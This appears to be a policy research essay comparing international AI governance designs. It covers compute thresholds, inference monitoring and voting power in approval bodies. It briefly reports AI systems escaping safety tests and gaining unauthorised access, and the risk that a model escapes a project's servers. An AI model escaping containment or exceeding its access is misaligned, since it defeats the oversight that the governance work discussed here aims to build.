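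None of these European projects would restrict other developers. Some governments want more international control, but through oversight rather than joint development. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing before companies release advanced models. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Of MacAskill's nine founders, at least Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed.

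### The designs side by side

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Bridge-powers partnership | IOCCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state | Nine founders; other states and companies can buy in | Mid-sized AI economies | Any state |
| Votes | Not specified | By equity: US 52%, other founders 15%, later members up to 23%, countries in good standing 10% | Not specified | No fixed weights; about 30% of members can switch off compute |
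| Research agenda | Provably safe designs, then science, then general systems | Members set limits; contracted companies build | Appointed managers, under government oversight | Executive; safe AI and defences first |
| Who may use the models | Members share vetted results | Members and countries in good standing | Members, on terms they have yet to agree | Members, for approved and monitored uses |
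| What outsiders receive | Export controls on chips | Model access and profits, if in good standing | Nothing guaranteed | Pressure to join |
| Banned outside the project | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Unapproved training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Nothing | Research above a threshold that falls over time |

### Should one project escape the ban?

The case for MAGIC rests on the claim that large training runs could produce AI that nobody can control. If that is right, putting an international body in charge of a run doesn't make it safe, because a model that could escape from a company's servers might also escape from MAGIC's. The September statement warned that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. For this reason, the 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives no institution a general right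 to exceed its limit, though it exempts certain kinds of work.

*Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, replies that the cap on everyone else would remove the race, so the project could study powerful systems without having to hurry. The isolated network and strict staff vetting in the MAGIC design might also contain a dangerous model better than a commercial laboratory would.

This is a good reply if the cap holds everywhere and the project is willing to stop. MAGIC's formal rule is strong, because it would stay at existing levels of ability until it had proof of safety. But its own researchers would presumably judge the proof, and their careers would depend on continuing. MacAskill's project is meant to build superintelligence eventually, and he would accept getting AGI sooner if its developers gained more control over the pace. Member states would vote by special majority on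 deploying a finished model, but starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could order one alone. The IOCCR handles this better, since a large enough minority of states could impose a pause even if the organisation objected.

An exempt project could also create danger through its safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that achieves the same ability with a smaller model. If the method leaked, other developers could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them even with member states, which weakens the promise that members share the benefits.

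### Would a monopoly put too much power in one place?

MacAskill lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies. He answers that the realistic alternative may be a project run by the US government alone, and that several democracies would be harder to turn into a dictatorship than one, because each would fear the others and insist on checks. The case for the IOCCR is similar in that competition would itself leave a few companies or governments with enormous power.

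That argument is persuasive against a purely American project, but less so against a world in which several companies and countries have comparable systems and governments regulate them all. It also does not address commercial favouritism. The company that won the contract would get publicly funded runs several times larger than before, while its competitors would need the project's permission to exceed the threshold. The United States would, however, at least need allied votes to choose the contractor.

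MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. When the Intelsat talks reopened in 1969, the United States still needed other countries to host ground stations. But a government that already controlled AGI might not need its partners, and they would have little to bargain with except the kill switches.

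### Unrepresentative founders and slow committees

The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's people. MacAskill says this is unjust to most of the rest, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. The 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing wouldn't change much. Brazil's free share would be about 0.16%, most of it for population, and a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment, so Brazil would have to buy a larger share to get one. The original Intelsat became more representative, but its founders kept their original terms for more than eight years. If the important decisions about AI come early, later reform won't help the countries that had no say in them.

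Adding members could slow a project down, and even one with few members might be too slow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals that draw on nuclear governance, notes the concern that AI development will outpace institutions. Forethought answers that Intelsat took only two years to set up and launched its first satellite eight months later. But COMSAT had ordered that satellite before the countries signed, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after talks on them opened.

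Delay matters more if a project has competitors. MAGIC could work with slow committees if its ban held, and slowing down is part of its purpose. The bridge powers would have to keep up with American and Chinese companies, so they would need managers who can start a job without waiting for ministers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes a plan by France, Germany and the Commission to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is that plan under a new name, as seems likely, it launched about eight months late and will not have a working laboratory for several more months.

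## Calculations: when job approval becomes a licence for all advanced AI

An approval body licenses advanced AI in practice if developers can't work without its permission and it can refuse more or less as it likes. A design does this fully when five conditions hold:

1. There is too little compute outside the pool to train or run an advanced model.
2. Approval starts far below the size of the leading training runs.
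3. Reviewers have wide discretion over their grounds for refusing.
4. Applicants have no presumption of approval.
5. The body reviews inference as well as training.

Developers have to apply for approval when little compute is available outside the pool and the thresholds for review are low. The decision is hard to predict when the approving body has wide discretion and there is no presumption of approval. If the body also reviews inference, it controls how models are used as well as how they are made.

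The 2025 draft agreement gives reviewers wide discretion over training runs that need approval and, outside the carve-outs, gives applicants no presumption in their favour. Arithmetic can help with the other three conditions.

### Training runs

The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, so 16 chips would do about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate, they would reach the approval threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days, the separate post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about ten weeks, and the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. A run that passed any of these limits would still be illegal on a small cluster, but no inspector would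 be monitoring it.

The leading training runs are far larger. OpenAI used nearly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic's models may need less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

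The table applies Scher and colleagues' assumed speed to these runs and to Bhatia's figures for older models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4 days | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 years | 80 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 42 years | 670 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Up to 10<sup>26</sup> | Up to 200 years | Up to 3,200 |
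| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 990 years | 16,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nearly 10<sup>27</sup> | Nearly 2,000 years | Nearly 32,000 |

Changing the assumed speed changes these times but not the conclusion. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, everything takes two and a half times as long. Even a cluster running at its full theoretical speed would need nearly 1,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra.

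The draft would therefore have let OpenAI train GPT-2 without approval, but not GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, which used 2.6 times the amount of compute at which the ban begins. The draft bans advanced training and licenses only smaller runs below that threshold. A larger run is legal only with a carve-out, so the decision to grant one is in effect a licensing decision for anyone who wants to train a model on the scale of today's leading ones.

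### Thresholds that start high

Belfield's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and MacAskill's of 10<sup>27</sup> are much closer to the frontier. GPT-6 Astra would have fallen just below MacAskill's. But Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a threshold equal to today's largest run would, three years from now, be less than 1% of the largest run. A rule that applied to almost no developers when states signed it could then cover every serious developer without amendment.

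The number of applications would grow too. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend continues, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, an average of nearly 60 new models a year. Belfield's forecast of just a few applicants would therefore hold only if the threshold rose, as he expects.

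Developers have discussed limits based on what a model can do, which wouldn't go out of date in the same way. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) gives Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An approval body that relied on loss alone could miss a large gain in ability at that stage.

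### How much compute outside the pool is too little

Someone with 32,000 H100s, about 0.2% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, could train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in a year. To make such a run impossible outside the pool, the pool would have to hold about 99.8% of all AI compute or prevent anyone from linking 32,000 of the remaining chips. The median estimate of smuggled chips is about 20 times that number, although under the draft, governments now hosting those chips would have to declare them if they joined.

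Hiding 32,000 chips would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 3,200 chips for a year, which falls in the uncertain range. If Anthropic can build leading models with that much compute, a hidden project might be able to as well, if it knew Anthropic's methods. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and he thinks Anthropic's strongest models may have needed several times more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

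### Running models on 16 chips

Inference needs far less compute. An open model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) needs about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per token, because each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. Chips usually run well below their peak speed during inference because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. At 10% of peak, 16 H100s would process about 53,000 tokens a second, or 4.6 billion a day.

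If a person uses 10,000 tokens a day, the cluster could serve about 460,000 people. An agent that works all day, reading files and checking its own work, might use 10 million tokens a day, so the same cluster could run only about 460 such agents.

| Assumption changed | Tokens a day | People served | Agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 billion | 460,000 | 460 |
| 3 billion active parameters | 46 billion | 4.6 million | 4,600 |
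| 300 billion active parameters | 460 million | 46,000 | 46 |
| 2% of peak speed | 920 million | 92,000 | 92 |
| 30% of peak speed | 14 billion | 1.4 million | 1,400 |
| 16-bit numbers | 2.3 billion | 230,000 | 230 |

These results are much less certain than the training results. Combining the best and worst values for model size and speed gives a range of 9 to about 14,000 agents. The thousandfold difference between a person and an agent is also an assumption, and agents vary greatly in how much they read and write.

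Serving a basic chatbot to a billion people would take about 35,000 H100s, again about 0.2% of the world's compute. If a body refused to let the chatbot run on pooled chips, small clusters outside the pool could replace much of the service. Agents would be harder to replace. On the same assumptions, all the AI compute in the world could run about 490 million of them. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, which assumes cheap models. A million agents would need about 35,000 H100s, either at one site or spread across thousands of small ones. A body that reviewed inference would therefore have much more control over large-scale automated work than over chatbots.

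### Is it still safe to leave inference alone?

The 2025 draft leaves people largely free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to do much to help create superintelligence. They accept that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model could automate a substantial part of AI development. Barnett explains that such a model could quickly find better algorithms through inference alone, without exceeding the training limit.

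Evidence from 2026 makes the premise look weaker. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, and the company now measures how much of its AI research is done by AI. OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has also risen sharply, according to Stewart. Outside the AI companies, *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) examined a Harvard research cluster with 2,000 GPUs over nearly four weeks in July 2026. Agents were a minority of users but accounted for a substantial share of the jobs and computing time.

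This evidence doesn't prove that today's models could produce superintelligence if left running. The Harvard cluster serves many fields besides AI, and an agent that submits jobs may only be carrying out a person's plan. Spending on coding agents measures how much companies use them, and is weak evidence of how much they speed up research. Still, Scher and colleagues argue for setting limits before anyone is sure of the danger, and by that standard it would be hard to justify signing the same draft today without limiting inference.

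Inference can also be dangerous even when it doesn't advance AI research. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. At that price, keeping agents off large clusters wouldn't prevent such attacks.

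The draft treaty might already allow officials to review inference, and even to license it. Article VIII restricts some AI research, whoever does it, and Article VII requires chips to be switched off if the Technical Body can't be sure that nobody is using them for prohibited activities. If an agent designing a better training method counts as prohibited research, the Technical Body could demand to see what agents are doing before it lets a data centre stay on. Scher and colleagues probably wrote Article VII with training in mind, since that is the example it gives.

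### Looking for forbidden uses

Barnett describes two ways to control inference once dangerous models exist. One is to let people run any model but look for forbidden uses, such as developing biological weapons or doing AI research.

Companies already do some of this on their own services. Simple monitoring would be easy to require, since four large vendors already count the tokens in every request, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing inference. An approval body could use these counts to separate heavy users from ordinary ones without reading anyone's messages. If it reviewed only accounts that used more than a million tokens a day, it would review the typical agent in the example but not the typical person. But a user could split an agent's work among many accounts. And at Harvard, agents and people shared the same accounts, so the researchers had to infer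 which use came from agents.

Token counts also don't show what the work is for. Reviewers or their software would have to examine requests and answers to find out. Suppose a billion people each made ten requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, producing 10 million false alarms a day. If each reviewer could check 500 a day, the body would need 20,000 reviewers for the false alarms alone. The body would probably block many requests automatically instead, and whoever wrote the blocking rules would decide what a billion people could ask about chemistry, computer security or AI itself.

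Even perfect access to the computation might not be enough. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that misuse often depends on what someone does with a result. The bacterial genome model could give the same answer to a scientist looking for an antibiotic and to someone making a weapon.

### Running only approved models

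The other option is to check that chips run only models the body has approved as safe. Reviewers would decide once per model and would not have to read conversations. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas on chips, called trusted execution environments, that could help show that the model in use is the one evaluators tested. They add that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined government from cheating.

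This protects privacy better, but it is much closer to licensing, because a service can't start until reviewers approve its model. If they looked for forbidden uses instead, it could run unless they found a problem. Refusing approval, or withdrawing it later, would affect every user of the service at once. Governments have already intervened over particular models, as the United States did with its June 2026 order on Anthropic's. Developers also update their models often, so the body would have to decide which updates needed a new application. If all of them did, a company could wait weeks to fix a fault in a service that hundreds of millions of people use.

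Approving a model also means approving nearly everything it can do. The ability that GLM 5.3 used to attack Firefox would also help a programmer find and repair the same weakness, so a reviewer would have to either refuse a useful coding model or accept the attacks. In practice, an approving body would probably let weaker models run freely and restrict what people could do with the strongest.

How much discretion this gives officials depends partly on the hardware. Aarne and Petrie propose a secure processor on each AI chip. In one version, each device would need an operating licence signed by the local government, and they warn that a government could abuse this power over individual users. In another version, chips would enforce a common set of rules, and changing the rules would require signatures from all or most of the participating states. This would prevent an official from singling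 out one company's chips. But the chips could enforce only rules they could check automatically, which excludes many of the hard cases.

### Efficient algorithms, open weights and dispersed chips

The body's control over advanced AI would weaken if developers kept reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 1,000 times as much compute as the draft's limit allows. At the lowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold saving each year, developers could fit an equally capable model under the limit in a little over six years. At the highest, a sixtyfold saving each year, they could do it in 20 months. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but the restrictions may fail, especially if agents can do the research.

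The body could respond by lowering its thresholds, which would bring in more applicants. Scher and colleagues note that with a threefold saving each year, the minimum cluster size that needs monitoring would have to fall just as fast. The limit of 16 H100s would drop to a single chip in about two and a half years. They think it would eventually reach consumer computers, which governments might be unable to monitor and, in their view, should not monitor.

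Refusing permission to run a model achieves little if people already have its weights. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so even the largest open models would fit on an unmonitored cluster of that size, though with little memory left for simultaneous users. Newer hardware may allow more inference within the same limit, because H100-equivalents measure only raw speed, and Bogaart and colleagues report that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's raw speed suggests. The draft partly addresses this by also limiting the cluster's memory.

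Growth in the number of chips makes the problem harder. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued for two years and algorithms improved threefold a year, about 3,500 H100s could do what 32,000 can do today, and the world would have about 186 million. The pool would then have to hold 99.998% of all compute to leave too little outside it for a run with the same results. This calculation assumes both trends continue, but an agreement that controlled chip factories might slow the growth in computing capacity.

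Evasion matters less for applicants who obey the law. A hospital, university or listed company will not hide 3,500 chips or train a model on smuggled ones. If the rules require approval, these applicants need it even when the pool holds only 90% of the world's compute. The body could therefore decide which hospitals may train a tumour detector even if it failed to stop a secret government project.

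## Voting theory: how much power each state would have

Law-abiding applicants would need the approval body's permission, so it matters which members could grant or refuse it. A member's share of the votes is a poor measure of that power. Under a simple majority rule, a state with 52% of the votes always wins, and the members holding the other 48% have no power. If three members hold 49%, 49% and 2%, any two of them make a majority, so the smallest has as much power as each of the others.

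### Measuring power

The Banzhaf index measures how often one member's vote decides the result. To find it, take every possible combination of yes and no votes among the other members and count those in which this member's vote would change the outcome. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, give the formula. In a body with M members, let ω be the number of winning coalitions, meaning groups with enough votes to pass a proposal, and let ω<sub>k</sub> be the number that include member k. The probability that k's vote is decisive is

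ψ<sub>k</sub> = (2ω<sub>k</sub> − ω) / 2<sup>M−1</sup>

and k's share of the total power is

β<sub>k</sub> = ψ<sub>k</sub> / (ψ<sub>1</sub> + ψ<sub>2</sub> + … + ψ<sub>M</sub>).

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. On the same assumption, *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) defines a voting system's efficiency as the probability that a random coalition wins, or ω / 2<sup>M</sup>. Low efficiency means that proposals are hard to pass.

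### Votes in proportion to compute

If votes followed the shares of compute that Abecassis and colleagues gave in November 2025, the United States would have 75 votes, China 15, and all other states, voting as one bloc, 10.

| Votes needed | Power of the US | Power of China | Power of the others | Random proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 80 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 38% |
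| 86 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 25% |
| 91 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13% |

With a quota of 80, three coalitions can win: the United States with China (90 votes), the United States with the others (85), and all three together. The United States is essential to all three, China only to the first, and the others only to the second, so the United States holds three of the five decisive positions. China has 50% more votes than the others but the same power. When the quota rises to 86, the United States and the others fall one vote short, so the others can no longer affect any result.

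These results depend on how the chips are counted. Epoch AI's October 2026 count gives the United States 72%, China 10% and everyone else 18%. Under that count, the power shares stay the same with a quota of 80, but with a quota of 86 China and the others swap places, giving the others a veto and China no power. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to fight over whether China's total includes smuggled chips, or whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American.

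It also matters whether the smaller states vote together. The next table divides their 10 votes among ten states and adds two other rules. Under "one state, one vote", a proposal needs seven of the twelve members. Under the double majority, it needs more than half the compute and more than half the states.

| Rule | US | China | Each smaller state | Random proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
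| 51 votes by compute | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 80 votes by compute | 50% | 12% | 4% | 41% |
| 86 votes by compute | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| One state, one vote | 8% | 8% | 8% | 39% |
| Double majority | 27% | 7% | 7% | 25% |

Under one state, one vote, the ten smaller states could outvote the two that own nearly all the chips. The double majority prevents this by giving the United States a veto, though the United States would still need six other states to pass anything. Because the United States supplies the compute majority by itself, the other states' compute has no effect on the result, and China would be no more powerful than a state with a fifteenth of its compute.

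If the quota were 91, the ten smaller states would gain a lot by voting as a bloc, because together they would have a veto. If they voted separately, the United States and China would need only one of them, and each smaller state would have almost no power.

### Votes in proportion to population

Lionel Penrose noticed a flaw in weighting votes by population when he studied voting in the United Nations after the Second World War. Each government casts all its country's votes the same way, however divided its people are. Życzkowski and Słomczyński give an example in which Italians split 30 million to 29 million in favour of a proposal, most Maltese also favour it, and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. Italy votes yes with the weight of 59 million people, so Italy and Malta defeat Spain, even though about 72 million people oppose the proposal and fewer than 31 million support it.

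Penrose's solution starts with the individual voter. In a country with N voters who make up their minds independently, the probability that one person's vote decides the national result is about

√(2 / πN).

If everyone votes yes or no at random, one voter's chance of deciding a national vote is roughly 1 in 1,250 in a country of 1 million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. Each voter in the larger country has a tenth of the influence, so that country should have ten times the power in the international body to give all citizens equal influence there. This means each country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population. China has about four times as many people as the United States and would get about twice as many votes. The United States would get about eight times as many as New Zealand.

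Even then, each state's power matches its share of the votes only if the quota is right. Życzkowski and Słomczyński derive an approximate best quota of 1/2 + 1/√(πM), where M is the number of members. This is 61% for 27 members and 54% for 190.

The square-root rule assumes that people within each country disagree with one another. If everyone in a country wanted the same thing, its power should instead be proportional to its population. People could easily agree that their own country should get more computing time, though they would probably be more divided on whether a model is safe. The rule also assumes that governments follow the majority of their citizens, which is doubtful for unelected governments.

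A proposal in the Council of the European Union generally needs a double majority of 55% of the states and 65% of the population. According to Życzkowski and Słomczyński, this benefits the largest countries, which gain from the population count, and the smallest, which gain from the count of states, at the expense of medium-sized countries. The same rule in an approval body could disadvantage many of the "bridge powers" that Abecassis and colleagues want to bring together.

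### The two main designs

The United States and China must both agree to decisions of the Executive Council in the 2025 draft agreement, so each has half the power and every other state has none. Power is divided the same way between the two inspectors who approve training runs. Scher and colleagues would also make the Council's members pay for the regular budget. Adding a third Council member with a veto would reduce each member's share of power to a third. It would also halve the proportion of proposals that pass when members vote at random, from 25% to 12.5%.

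Voting power is harder to calculate under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, because it's unclear which equity would carry votes. The equity is split among the United States (52%), the other eight founders (15%), countries in good standing (10%) and later members (23%). Companies that buy in can't vote. The draft doesn't specify whether non-member countries in good standing can vote, or whether unsold shares count in the total.

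| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Ordinary decisions | Decisions needing two thirds of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with states buying the whole 23% | 52% | US decides alone | US can block but needs help to pass |
| All except the 23%, because companies bought it or nobody has yet | 67.5% | US decides alone | US decides alone |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | US decides alone | US decides alone |

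The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would therefore start with complete control. It would lose that control once other states had bought more than 1% of the equity, or more than 11% if countries in good standing couldn't vote. Until then, it could amend the treaty or exclude a new member by itself. It could also declare that a country was no longer in good standing, which would cut that country off from AI-related trade.

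If all the equity carries votes and each group votes as a bloc, the United States has 3/5 of the power over major decisions, the other founders together have 1/5, and later members together have 1/5. Countries in good standing have no power, because their 10% can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. If those eight voted together, they would have half the power over major decisions with 15% of the votes, while states that had paid for 23% of the votes would have no power over those decisions. This requirement protects the smaller founders much better than their votes do, but it makes investing a poor way for later members to buy influence. The United States could still decide alone on outside training runs, since those seem to count as ordinary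 decisions.

### What vetoes cost

A veto protects its holder, but several vetoes can block most jobs. Suppose each member would refuse 20% of harmless jobs, independently of the others. If every member has a veto, the share of harmless jobs that passes is 0.8<sup>n</sup> for n members. The alternative in the table lets a job go ahead unless more than half the members object.

| Members | Jobs that pass if anyone can refuse | Jobs that pass unless a majority objects |
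|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 9 | 13% | 98% |

The 20% figure is only an illustration, and real refusals wouldn't be independent. Under the 2025 draft, 80% of jobs would pass if both inspectors always objected to the same ones, and 60% would pass if their objections never overlapped. With nine members, the share could be anywhere from 80% down to zero, because members who each refuse a different fifth of the jobs could together refuse them all.

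Vetoes also stop more dangerous jobs, which is the best argument for them. Suppose each of nine members notices the danger in 60% of dangerous jobs, again independently. The body then stops almost all dangerous jobs if one objection is enough to refuse a job, but only 73% if refusal takes a majority. Requiring four objections is a reasonable compromise, because the body stops 90% of dangerous jobs and lets through 91% of harmless ones. Letting any one member refuse a job therefore makes sense only if there is reason to think that missing the other 10% of dangerous jobs would be disastrous. Scher and colleagues have such a reason for runs that might produce superintelligence, but it is hard to see one for training a tumour detector.

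Vetoes can also make a dangerous run hard to stop. The 2025 draft lets either government veto a pause order, so if each independently opposed a fifth of pause orders, only 64% would take effect. A body mainly concerned with safety would instead let either government impose a pause.

### Four real voting systems

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes mostly by contribution. Each member's quota determines how much money it must provide, how much it can normally borrow and most of its voting power, according to the IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas* (2023). Every member also gets some basic votes. The United States has 17.42% of the quotas and 16.49% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Ethiopia and 16 other African countries share one seat on the board and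 together have 1.40% of the votes.

Changing the quotas requires an 85% majority, so the United States can block a change with less than a fifth of the votes. It has used this position before. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) recounts that in December 2018 G20 leaders called for agreement on quotas by the following autumn, and the US Treasury declared its opposition that same month.

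A change can stall even when the government with the veto supports it, as the latest attempt shows. In December 2023 the IMF's governors voted to raise every quota by 50%. By October 29, 2025, 132 countries with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and without it the total could have reached only about 83%, too little to pass. The IMF's board extended the deadline to May 2026, and then by another six months (IMF, 2026). In October 2026 the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports. In practice, then, Congress holds the veto as well as the government. The increase stalled even though it would leave the US veto intact, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points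 out.

An earlier IMF reform, from 2010, needed a double majority of three fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the voting power. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* lists 149 countries that had accepted the reform by January 2016, when it came into force.

The IMF kept working through these delays. It needed only a majority of the votes cast to extend the deadline, and it maintained its lending capacity with temporary loans from members. An approval body could likewise decide on jobs by majority and require a larger majority to change its rules. But compute thresholds would be among those rules, and they may need to change quickly as algorithms improve.

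Fixed shares also go out of date. China's IMF quota is slightly smaller than Japan's, although its economy is several times as large, and India's is smaller than Britain's. Votes based on compute would go out of date much faster. Any correction would need the agreement of the countries that benefited from the outdated shares.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, gives technically advanced countries seats instead of extra votes. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing board chooses 13 for their nuclear technology, and all the agency's members elect the other 22. Each board member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority and nobody has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against the finding. The board can refer a country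 to the UN Security Council, but only the Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, can impose binding sanctions.

The Security Council has 15 members. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. If abstentions are ignored, each permanent member has 16.7% of the power and each of the other ten has 1.7%. If every member voted yes or no at random, 2.6% of proposals would pass. A veto can also end monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although 13 of the 15 members voted for it and China abstained. If an approval body's inspectors had a mandate that the same five countries had to renew regularly, any one of the five could end it in the same way.

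The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, pays for developing countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its Executive Committee, which approves projects. If the committee tries and fails to reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of each group. Developed countries provide the money but can't approve anything without support from developing ones. If all 14 members vote, blocking a project takes five members, or four from the same group.

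The table applies the earlier assumption, that each member independently refuses a fifth of harmless jobs, to all these rules.

| Rule | Who can block alone | Harmless jobs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two inspectors, 2025 draft | Either | 64% |
| IMF, 85% majority | United States | Less than 80% |
| IAEA Board, simple majority | Nobody | Nearly 100% |
| Security Council | Any of five | 33% |
| Montreal Protocol fund | Nobody | 86% |

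For approving ordinary jobs, the Montreal rule looks like the best of these, because neither group can dominate the other and one hostile government can't block a hospital's model. It would be less suitable for a potentially catastrophic run. The United States accepted the rule for a fund that has spent a few billion dollars over more than three decades, but that is little evidence that it would accept the same rule for most of the world's AI chips. The fund also gives money away, so a country it turns down can still replace its chemicals at its own expense.

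### Contribution, population or equal votes

The main argument for weighting votes by contribution is that it would help get the body started. States that own the chips can refuse to pool them, and they are unlikely to hand them to a body that regularly outvotes them. MacAskill gives the United States its majority for this reason. The European supercomputing body also weights some of its votes by money. But if votes were weighted by compute, a state could gain votes by buying chips, so a body meant to slow AI development would reward its members for speeding it up. Weighting votes by money paid into the pool would avoid this.

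Weighting votes by population makes the most sense if the body exists to prevent a catastrophe or share the benefits of AI. Dangerous AI would harm people without chips as much as people with them. But population weights would give India and China the most votes, and the United States would probably refuse to join. The square-root rule would reduce their lead but not remove it.

Equal votes for every state fit the legal principle that states are equals, and they give small countries a reason to enforce the rules on their own territory. A worldwide pool needs that enforcement because a hidden data centre could be in any country. But equal votes would also let countries with a tiny fraction of the world's people decide what everyone else may run. Giving blocs of states equal votes, as the Montreal fund does, avoids some of these problems, but someone has to decide which states belong in each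 bloc. China, for example, could plausibly claim a place among either the leading AI powers or the developing countries.

### What the index leaves out

Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe their approach as "purely normative, not descriptive". It measures the power that the voting rules give each member and works best when alliances change from one issue to the next. In an approval body, the United States and its allies might vote together on most jobs involving China. The Banzhaf index would then overstate the power of members whose votes were predictable and understate the power of members who might vote either way.

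Members can also bargain. A government might approve another country's training run in return for support on trade, or offer chips for a vote. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously despite the American majority, which a count of winning coalitions would not predict.

Some countries have power beyond their votes. If the eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan split their 15% equally, the Netherlands would have less than 2% of the votes. But makers of advanced chips depend on the Dutch company ASML. MacAskill suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States, sell to China or build a rival project. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close.

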